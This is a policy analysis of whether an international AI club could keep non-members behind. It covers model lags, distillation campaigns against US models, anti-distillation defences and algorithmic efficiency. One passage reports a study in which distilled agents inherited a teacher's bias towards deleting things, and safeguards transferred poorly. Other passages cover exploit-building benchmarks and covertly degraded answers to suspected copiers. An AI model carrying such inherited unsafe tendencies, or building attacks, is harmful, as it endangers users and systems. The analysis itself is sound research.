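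Developers can train a model on exercises that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its usefulness. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were two months old. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on.

GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 91%, against 96% for GPT-5.5 and 93% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, it scored 42%, against 78% for GPT-5.5 and 80% for Mythos Preview. Tuning and the difficulty of the tests may each explain some of the difference between the gaps on the two tests. Strong models answer nearly all the science questions correctly, so their scores on that test can't differ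 much.

How a model compares with its rivals also depends on which skills its developer reports. Z.ai says GLM-5.3, its August 2026 model, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding known security flaws, slightly ahead of the best American models. But according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. In a third test, it completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

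The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimates that it trails the US frontier by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's, using a preliminary score that the blogger calculated. The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, 24 of them for vision or agents and none for cybersecurity, chemistry or biology.

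Some of the errors make open models look further behind than they are. CAISI tested the American models with their outer safety filters switched off, but ordinary customers get the filtered versions. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks. A state that wants a model for hacking may therefore find the practical gap smaller than the measured one, since the closed model may refuse. AISI thinks its results also slightly understate the open models' performance, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

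### Models that developers keep back

Lags are usually measured between public releases, but companies often have a better model before the public sees it. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Fable 5, the related public model, came out in June. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February, which would be 114 days before Fable 5's release. They don't think such delays are new, since OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training.

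Epoch's average includes only models with enough public test results, so it probably understates the lead of the best closed models. Government testers can sometimes fill this gap. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, which scored 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. Comparisons still leave out any model that a company doesn't share with outside testers.

scaling01 estimates that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview's general ability around March 2027, eleven months after its announcement, with a range of roughly nine to fourteen. This is more than twice the same blogger's backward-looking figure for Kimi K3. It is also a projection from a trend line, and GLM-5.3 gives some reason to expect a shorter wait, at least for hacking. Its 54% on ExploitBench, four months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, is close to the 57% that CAISI measured for that model. Z.ai and CAISI may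 have run the test differently, though, and it covers one skill.

An unreleased model gives a state a reason to join only if the club lets members use it. If Anthropic keeps a model to itself, members go without it just as outsiders do. The club could lengthen the effective lag by giving members early access to such models, much as G7 leaders discussed doing for "trusted partners". With a public lag of four months and a 114-day head start for members, leakage in the doubling case would fall from 0.79 to 0.64. But companies often hold a model back because they think it is dangerous, so a club that wanted to reduce risk would be giving the most worrying models to more governments.

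### What buyers pay for the newest models

Using an older or open model can save a lot of money. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, using the developers' advertised prices. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Open models have less of a price advantage over smaller American models. On seven CAISI benchmarks, V4 Pro cost anywhere from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model of similar ability.

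Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and the price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, while Z.ai charges $4.40 for GLM-5.3. But K3 uses fewer output tokens to finish the same work, and Artificial Analysis found that both models cost about $2 per task on its index.

Many buyers still choose the expensive models. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026. Z.ai took in $105 million in all of 2025, according to CAISI. Even if Z.ai's revenue doubled in 2026, as it has every year since 2022, Anthropic's would be about 300 times as large. Revenue exaggerates the difference in use, however, because open models are cheap and other companies can sell them. Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's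 API handled at the end of March. Nobody can calculate exact shares of use because firms that run open models on their own machines don't report their usage.

Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used DeepSeek-R1, the open model that alarmed investors in January 2025, for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. If they are right, the revenue figures partly reflect a period when the open alternatives were worse than they are now.

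A customer who pays an extra $9 a task for the newer model must think it is worth at least $9 more. The extra value may come from the software around the model, security guarantees or habit. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their set of benchmarks, partly because Anthropic has built better products around Fable 5. A club can withhold those products along with the model, though outsiders can build their own.

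The premium also goes to the company that owns the model, so a state that joins and pays the market price gains less than the premium suggests. Suppose a task is worth $100 to a firm there when a frontier model does it for $15, and $80 when an open model does it for $6. The firm gains $85 with the frontier model and $74 with the open one, so outside the club it would keep 87% of the benefit. If the club supplied the frontier model free, the firm would gain $100, and the open model would replace only 74% of that. This is an argument for the subsidised access that O'Keefe proposed.

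These figures are invented, and the real ones will vary by country. Most of the premium probably comes from rich firms, where a slightly better programming assistant saves hours of highly paid work. Saving the same time is worth less where wages are lower, so Anthropic's revenue may overstate what a poorer state would lose by staying out.

An older model may be good enough for some kinds of hacking, as it is for translating documents. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

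### Why a published model stays available

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without needing Z.ai's service, by downloading the model from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, and running it on rented cloud servers. Any government with enough chips can do the same, though Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, requires a large number of them.

The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses these powers. As AISI points out, users can strip out the safeguards, pass copies on and run the model where nobody can monitor them. To withdraw the model, the club would have to find every copy of the file.

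Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that AI researchers were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release, partly because it was fast and nobody could roll it back to an earlier version. A government worried about an American "kill switch" might similarly settle for a six-month-old open model that nobody else could withdraw.

These permanent copies weaken the club less if the frontier keeps moving. Suppose outsiders are four months behind, the value of AI doubles yearly, and every developer stops publishing weights today. Leakage falls from 0.79 to below 0.72 within two months and to about 0.40 after a year, because the newest models outside the club fall further behind the frontier. If the club also freezes its own frontier, leakage stays at 0.79 however long the freeze lasts.

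### Whether developers will go on publishing

A company whose model trails the frontier can't charge frontier prices for it, but it can win users, including those who would not send their data to a server in China, by giving the model away. Free models also put pressure on the leaders' prices. Cloutier and colleagues describe a fear that capable open models will turn AI into an interchangeable commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading companies' profits. A challenger might welcome that. Investors don't seem to mind companies giving models away, since Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 to $65 billion in July.

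When a developer publishes a model's weights, hosts such as Fireworks can sell the model in competition with the developer, and this matters more as the model improves. OpenAI's behaviour fits this reasoning. It published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and released GPT-5, a closed model, two days later. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b scored nine points lower than GPT-5 and also lower than a model OpenAI had released the previous December. Meta, whose Llama models were among the first open models to approach the frontier, keeps its April 2026 flagship, Muse Spark, closed.

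Chinese companies have been inconsistent about publishing their models' weights. Alibaba withheld those of Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, but NDTV reports that it plans to publish those of Qwen3.8 Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. In August 2026 Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners at first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By mid-October Epoch listed it as the strongest open-weight model for hacking, so the restriction seems to have lasted two months at most. Even a delay that short could help a club, since in the doubling case a lag of six months rather than four was enough to make the invented state join.

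Outsiders need only one good model, so closing this route requires every capable developer to stop publishing. The open-weight models that led these comparisons in 2026 all came from Chinese companies, and a single government could order them all to stop. The task would be close to hopeless if the developers were many companies in many countries. A club could make such an order a condition of China's membership. If China stayed out, the club would have no such power over these companies, and Beijing might see free Chinese models as a way to weaken the club's offer to everyone else.

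## Distillation: experiments and records of copying from outputs

Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government say that several Chinese companies that publish strong open-weight models train them on answers from American models. If copying accounts for much of these companies' progress, the club could make open-weight models fall further behind by making copying harder, even without power over the companies that publish them. If copying accounts for little, blocking it would hardly change what a non-member can get.

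### How one model learns from another

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. A developer sends the teacher thousands of questions, keeps the answers, and adjusts the student's parameters to make it more likely to give the same answers. If the answers include the teacher's working, the developer can train the student on each step of a solution as well as the result. Developers call this training fine-tuning because the student has already learned from a large body of text and the new examples only adjust it.

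The developer needs only the teacher's answers, so securing the weights doesn't prevent copying. The teacher can also write practice problems, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, in which the student improves by trial and error. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes competitors using its Claude models for all of these purposes.

Anthropic accepts that distillation itself is legitimate, since AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) treats training small open models on frontier models' reasoning as equally routine. It also claims that anyone who can query a frontier model can reproduce a substantial share of its capability at a fraction of the original cost. That share varies by skill.

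### What students learn in experiments

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, the o1 family, in September 2024. Ten weeks later, *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported that a model trained on o1 answers had solved 13 of 30 problems from an American school competition, while o1-preview had solved 12. The researchers, mostly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, started with Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model already strong in maths, and fine-tuned it on tens of thousands of worked solutions.

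*Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that the student's teacher was a different model, o1-mini. That model solved 21 of the same problems. The student's lead of one problem over o1-preview could easily be luck. Huang and colleagues' table of maths results also omits the student's score before training on o1 answers, so it doesn't show how much the copying added.

Their next experiment gives more evidence on which skills transfer. They selected about 5,000 of the maths solutions in which the model checked and corrected itself, and translated them into Chinese. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Three experts marked its answers to 100 questions, many about long-term planning. The average mark rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one half of the questions and from 77.2 to 87.2 on the other.

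The student model's factual knowledge did not improve. Its accuracy on short factual questions in English stayed at about 10%, and on two Chinese tests it fell from 47% to 46% and from 69% to 63%. It sometimes produced fake web searches with made-up results. Training on a few thousand maths solutions can teach a model to check its work, but not facts missing from those solutions.

Two experiments from 2026 used smaller students. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 answers from one with 14 billion. The student scored 68% on competition maths, against the teacher's 78%, and 92% on programming problems, against 99%. Both models came from Alibaba's Qwen family, and Jiang notes that a student may learn more easily from a model in its own family. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) used a student with 3 billion parameters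 and a teacher from a different family. The student scored 57% on primary-school word problems, against the teacher's 87%, but only 15% on competition problems, against 62%. They also trained students on the summaries of reasoning that commercial frontier models show their users, and these students improved a lot on easy maths but little on hard maths.

Imitation is weaker still for long tasks, such as fixing a large program. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), student models practised long tasks in five domains and could query a stronger model during training but not in the final tests. Students trained to imitate the stronger model's responses succeeded 55.4% of the time, while those that used the same responses to judge and correct their own attempts succeeded 59.8% of the time. A version trained only on its own successes, without the stronger model, reached 52.1%, so access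 to that model added less than eight percentage points.

The students in these experiments are mostly far smaller than the models that matter to a club. Even in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), one of the newest experiments, they have roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A large student can absorb more from each answer, but it may also have less left to learn from a teacher only a few months ahead of it.

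A student can also pick up its teacher's faults. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students that learned from a teacher biased towards deleting things chose deletion 35.5% of the time on average, against 1.2% for the same model without that training. The students' rate varied from 9% to 60% between training runs. Safeguards may transfer less well. Anthropic expects unauthorised copies to lose most of them, and in Huang and colleagues' experiment the student's score on one of three safety tests fell from 92% to 86.5%, while the other two scores held steady or rose slightly. If copying spreads capabilities without safeguards, it reduces both the club's bargaining power and the safety the club exists to provide.

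### How much compute copying takes

Fine-tuning on a few thousand answers takes little computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If each of the 10,750 Shanghai examples ran to 8,000 tokens, about the length of the maths student's answers in the competition, one pass through them would take 6 × 72 billion parameters × 86 million tokens, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. MIRI's draft treaty would start monitoring training runs at 10<sup>22</sup> operations, more than 250 times as many. Sixteen H100 chips, the most the treaty would allow outside a monitored facility, could complete the pass in a few hours.

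The student's original training took far more, but Alibaba had already paid for it and published the weights. A non-member can avoid the same cost by starting from any open-weight model, but it would still have to pay to run the finished model for its hospitals, offices and programmers, and that cost grows with use however the model learned. Students that learn by trial and error also need much more compute than students that imitate, because they attempt each task many times.

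Anthropic argues that large-scale copying requires advanced chips, so distillation strengthens the case for chip export controls. It gives no figures, and it already supported the controls. A company training a model the size of Kimi K3 on millions of answers would need many chips, but a university improving a published model in one subject would need few.

### What the companies and agencies report

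In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 accounts it called fraudulent, to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. In a letter dated 10 June it attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, made between 22 April and 5 June, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* carries the Reuters account of the letter. Alibaba did not immediately respond.

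| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, at least | Main skills sought |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning over long tasks |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Programming, using software tools |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Programming, reasoning with tools, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, marking other models' answers |

Nobody outside Anthropic has checked these counts. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank that works on technological competition with China, calls them unverified allegations in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. That report's headline total of 44.8 million doesn't match the four counts it prints, which add up to 45.35 million. Anthropic has a commercial reason to want rivals restrained, but it offers some supporting evidence. It says that other companies saw the same actors on their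 own systems, and that the timing of MiniMax's requests matched MiniMax's public product plans. It also says that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within a day.

Even accurate counts would measure how much the developers asked, not how much their models learned. Alibaba's count is about 190 times DeepSeek's, yet DeepSeek made the model that alarmed investors in January 2025. Some of the exchanges may not be training material. In a September 2026 joint advisory on distillation by Chinese developers, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI say that MiniMax also used Claude for its own everyday programming.

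The advisory adds StepFun and Z.ai to the four companies Anthropic named and accuses all six of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies say that Z.ai alone had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. They call distillation "the critical core" of the companies' model development, based on the scale and sophistication of the copying. But large models usually learn first from trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so the copied answers can be only a small part of their training data and would have to matter mainly in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason and carry out tasks.

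Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used twelve American models to train its R1 and V3 models. Their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the models on the list. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, or the end date may be a mistake. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download.

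The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026 and Moonshot announced K3 in July, so the data was probably used in the last few weeks of K3's training. If the claim is right, an open-weight competitor can gain some of a new model's skill in much less time than open models' usual lag of about four months.

### How much of China's progress comes from copying

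In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Because the Chinese researchers describe their own methods, this evidence doesn't depend on American companies' counts. The Straits Times published the full review as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Besides the Shanghai experiment, the review covers a 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. In a 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems.

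The review shows that copying is common and has spread from universities into industry. It doesn't show that copying produced China's best models, since these papers describe narrow uses of American models, and the two that relied on GPT-4 or GPT-4o used models that were no longer the newest. In Reuters' reporting, a US official said Washington believes large-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

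Benchmark scores can't settle the argument, as SCSP acknowledges, because a model that copied and a model that improved on its own may get the same score. On Epoch AI's index, by SCSP's approximate reading, the gap between the best American and the best Chinese models shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025. Most of that narrowing came before late 2024, when the agencies' record of copying begins. The gap grew again to about 9 points by November 2025, while several of the alleged campaigns were running. This timing is evidence against a simple story in which distillation closed the gap, but only weak evidence, because earlier copying may have gone unnoticed.

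An analysis in Just Security makes the more modest claim that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". The evidence supports this claim but does not establish that copying is the core of the six companies' strategy.

When US Commerce Department officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July 2026, their Chinese counterparts called it a standard technique in AI development. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to a US official, but made no concrete commitments. After the September advisory, China's commerce ministry denied the accusations and said that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models" (Kobie, 2026, *What is AI distillation?*).

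The reply has some merit. Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate in general, and Reuters notes that it isn't illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to train competitors. American developers also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its Inkling model (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). And American companies are accused of training on other people's work without permission, as Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes.

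A club would therefore have to write its own rule about which copying it forbids and apply that rule to its own members. Existing law gives it little to build on. According to *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026), US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation in June 2026, even on a large scale.

### Defences and what they cost honest users

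**Detecting accounts.** Providers look for patterns of use that ordinary customers rarely produce, then close or limit the accounts. Anthropic spotted MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign still reached 13 million exchanges. Alibaba's campaign began two months after Anthropic described its improved defences, and in about six weeks it produced more exchanges than the other three campaigns combined. This record shows that Anthropic can recognise copying but gives much less reason to think it can prevent it, although nobody outside the company knows how many attempts it stopped early.

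Detection burdens honest customers through tighter identity checks, which Anthropic has introduced for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups. It also burdens those it wrongly flags. In a hypothetical example, a provider has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of which belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 22,500 distillers' accounts and nearly 100,000 others, so more than four in five flagged accounts would belong to honest customers.

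**Altering answers to suspected distillers.** The agencies recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. According to Help Net Security, providers could shorten the reasoning, vary the style, or send a suspect's questions to a weaker model without telling the customer. Customers flagged by mistake would then get worse answers and not know it.

This would also make the club's offer less attractive. A member state that built its health service or tax office on frontier models would want to know that it was getting full-strength answers, and a provider that reserves the right to weaken them secretly can't easily reassure it. The member would at least notice if the provider cut off the service altogether.

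Jiang's experiments suggest that altering answers does little to stop copying. Jiang applied nine variants of the defences to the teacher's answers before training the student, and also measured how each affected the teacher's own scores. The following rows show the strongest setting for each type of defence, with all figures in percentages.

| Defence | Student, maths | Student, programming | Teacher, maths |
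|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Reword answers heavily | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| Replace 30% of answers with wrong ones | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 |
| Cut answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 |
| Remove the reasoning | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

When Jiang replaced 30% of the answers with wrong ones, the student's maths score fell by about one point and the teacher's by 18, so honest users would lose far more than the copier. Jiang tested only the simplest kind of student, which accepts every answer it receives. A student that could check answers would do even better.

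Removing the reasoning steps was the only defence that badly hurt the student model's performance, and only in maths. Jiang suggests that programming performance held up because a program contains its own solution, so a provider can't hide the method without withholding the program itself.

The teacher's drop to 12.6% is puzzling. If the teacher worked out each answer before Jiang's software removed the steps, accuracy should have stayed about the same. The removal or the scoring may have lost correct answers, in which case the student may have done worse because its examples were wrong, not because they lacked reasoning. Commercial providers instead let the model reason out of view and show the user a summary, which should preserve accuracy but makes the answer harder to check. Allouah and colleagues found that students still learn from such summaries, which suggests that commercial models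 leak more than Jiang's result implies.

**Changing how the teacher writes.** Researchers have also designed ways for a model to word its answers so that they stay useful to readers but teach a student model less. On the primary-school problems, one such method cut the student's score from 57% to 34%. Allouah and colleagues then let the student give more weight to the most instructive answers, and its score recovered to 52%. Their own method, which needs less computation, held the score to 49%. The two methods lowered the teacher's accuracy on those problems by five or six points and made it 1.6 to 3.9 times as slow across both sets of maths problems. The slowdown is a serious drawback for a provider that is already short of chips.

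*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewriting the reasoning after the model has finished also lowers students' scores, including those of fairly capable students. But Allouah and colleagues found that such rewriting can seriously damage the reasoning customers read.

**Sharing data between companies.** A developer that one provider shuts out can turn to another, and the agencies' lists include models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic shares technical signs of copying with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and the agencies want the whole industry to do so. Nobody has published a measurement of how much copying this prevents. Industry-wide sharing would require rivals to exchange information about their customers, some of whom would object. A club could require every member's companies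 to take part, which may be the most useful thing it could add to what companies already do.

Partial success might be enough for the club. Suppose copying supplies half of outsiders' progress, they start four months behind, the frontier keeps moving, and the value of AI doubles yearly. If the club blocked all copying for a year, outsiders would fall six months further behind, and leakage would drop from 0.79 to 0.56. If copying supplied only a fifth of their progress, leakage would drop to 0.69, just below the threshold of 0.72 in the earlier invented example. If the defences then stopped only half the copying, leakage would be about 0.74 and the state would stay out.

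### Whether followers would stall if the frontier stopped

Huang and colleagues argue that a distilled model can never truly surpass its teacher. In their experiments and those of Jiang and Allouah, every student performed worse than its teacher. If companies that copy were limited in the same way, a club that halted development of more capable models could expect followers to catch up and go no further, which would make halting much less dangerous.

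But companies do more than imitate. In a February 2026 letter to a US congressional committee, quoted by Computer Weekly, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. It also said that Chinese developers had moved beyond copying reasoning to longer processes that combine artificial training data with a form of reinforcement learning. A model that learns by trial and error on problems with checkable answers isn't limited to its teacher's ability, because its score depends on whether the answer is right. A developer that has built such a process could continue without a teacher, though probably more slowly. A student can also learn from several teachers and combine their strengths.

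How far followers would get after a halt depends on how much of their progress is their own. As in the earlier example, followers who started four months behind would catch up four months after the halt, because until then they could still learn from the teacher. If half their earlier pace came from their own work, they would then move past the frozen frontier at half speed, and a year later they would be ahead by what used to take them six months. If only a fifth came from their own work, they would be ahead by what used to take a little over two months. In either case, followers would slow down but keep advancing, and the club would have some time to respond.

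The club could delay followers from catching up by restricting access to the frozen models as well. Followers without a teacher model, progressing at half speed, would need eight months to close a four-month gap. But members would get less use from the frozen models as the restrictions tightened.

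## Estimates of how fast algorithmic advances spread

A state that can't copy a frontier model's answers may still be able to copy the way its developers trained it. As algorithmic advances spread, they weaken both a chip embargo and any limit on the size of training runs. Researchers agree that the compute needed for a given capability falls quickly, but their estimates range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year.

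### How researchers measure efficiency

If one developer trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations and another matches it a year later with a quarter as many, algorithmic efficiency has improved fourfold. A developer that uses 10<sup>25</sup> operations with the new methods gets a model that would have needed 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> a year earlier. Researchers call the 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> figure "effective compute".

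Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed to reach a given score on predicting the next piece of a text halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, roughly a threefold fall each year. They fitted an equation to 231 models that relates a model's errors to its size, training data and year of publication. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It excludes the later training that produced reasoning models.

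For the newer estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability and then separated the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. They assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's ability, F is its training compute, k is how much ability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because each family shares the same data and algorithms. On average k was 0.168, and among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year.

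This figure depends heavily on k. If extra compute improves ability only a little, better methods must explain more of the improvement. The estimate was a 4-fold fall per year using one Llama family and a 20-fold fall using another, and the full range was 1 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each of 13 levels on the Artificial Analysis index, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for the least training compute used to reach that level. On the median line, training compute falls 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to the levels with better data shows a fall of about 60-fold.

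| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Progress among frontier models, leaving out those trained on another model's outputs | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with a capability that someone has already reached, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

Catching up usually takes fewer resources than going first. A follower knows that the goal is reachable, may have read about the method, and can train on the outputs of the leader's models. MIRI's figure already includes savings from such copying, so adding it to an estimate of leakage through distillation would count those savings twice. If the club blocked copying, the rate of catch-up would probably fall towards the lower estimates.

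The lines also depend on how much compute individual developers happened to use. At one level, the compute needed fell by a factor of 30,000 a year, partly because xAI had trained Grok 3, the first model to reach it, with an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less, but algorithms had not improved that much in a week. Without Grok 3, the line for that level still falls by a factor of about 3,000 a year. A critic commenting on the MIRI post suspected that a couple of models like Grok 3 accounted for the whole result. Without the two he named, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. The critic also argued that newer models get some of their apparent efficiency from tuning to benchmarks and from longer reasoning, which saves compute in training but uses more in every answer. Even so, the two sides forecast similar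 falls for the following year, by factors of about 13 and 20.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that algorithmic advances bring a 10-fold gain each year, with a range of 2 to 50, and attributes much of the gain to better training data. That would make the gains harder to pass on, because a paper can describe a data set without including it.

### Which states could afford last year's frontier

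*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A capability might first appear in a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If each H100 chip performs 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in practice, about 30% of its peak, a 90-day run would need roughly 214,000 chips. At the 2025 price implied by MIRI's draft treaty, about $31,000 a chip, they would cost $6.7 billion. The next table shows how this cost falls at each rate.

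| Yearly fall | Operations after one year | Chips and cost | Operations after two years | Chips and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 71,000, $2.2 billion | 5.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 24,000, $740 million |
| 6 times | 8.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 36,000, $1.1 billion | 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6,000, $190 million |
| 16 times | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 13,000, $420 million | 2.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 840, $26 million |
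| 60 times | 8.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3,600, $110 million | 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 60, $2 million |

At threefold, only large economies and a few rich smaller ones could repeat the run within two years. At sixfold, the middle-income state from the earlier example could repeat it as a national project after two years. At sixteenfold, a university consortium could, and at sixtyfold, a small company could. Renting the chips would cut these costs considerably, since they last for years and the run takes three months.

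The table makes catching up look easier than it is. Developers need engineers and good data, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) shows that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. The highest rates are also mostly for modest capabilities. At the three highest capability levels for which MIRI could fit a trend line, the yearly reductions were 2-fold, 11-fold and 6-fold, with each line based on two models.

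Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found a similar split in data on 809 models. Between early 2023 and late 2024, methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, or about threefold a year. But the least compute any model used to reach one low score fell by a factor of 50 among the main developers, and by a factor of nearly 8,000 with small developers included. Outsiders can therefore expect modest models that take little compute to train well before they can train anything near the frontier.

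The estimates matter even more for a club that limits the size of training runs. The compute needed to train the capability in the table would fall below the 10<sup>24</sup>-operation ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty after 5.7 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, 3.5 years at sixfold and 2.2 years at sixteenfold. At sixtyfold, by the end of the second year, sixteen H100s, the treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster, could train it in eleven months. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that a club would have to keep lowering its ceiling, and that control through compute would eventually fail if one consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model. This is why the treaty restricts research as well as chips.

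Better algorithms also make models cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that they cut the cost of running open-weight models of fixed ability by a factor of 3.2 a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. At that rate, a non-member whose chips could meet only half its demand for AI could meet all of it in about seven months, if demand stayed the same. Chip controls therefore have to tighten over time to keep the same effect on a non-member's use of AI.

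### Why leaders can stay ahead while capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that falling costs both let more developers reach an existing capability (the access effect) and let every developer, including the richest, do more with the same money (the performance effect).

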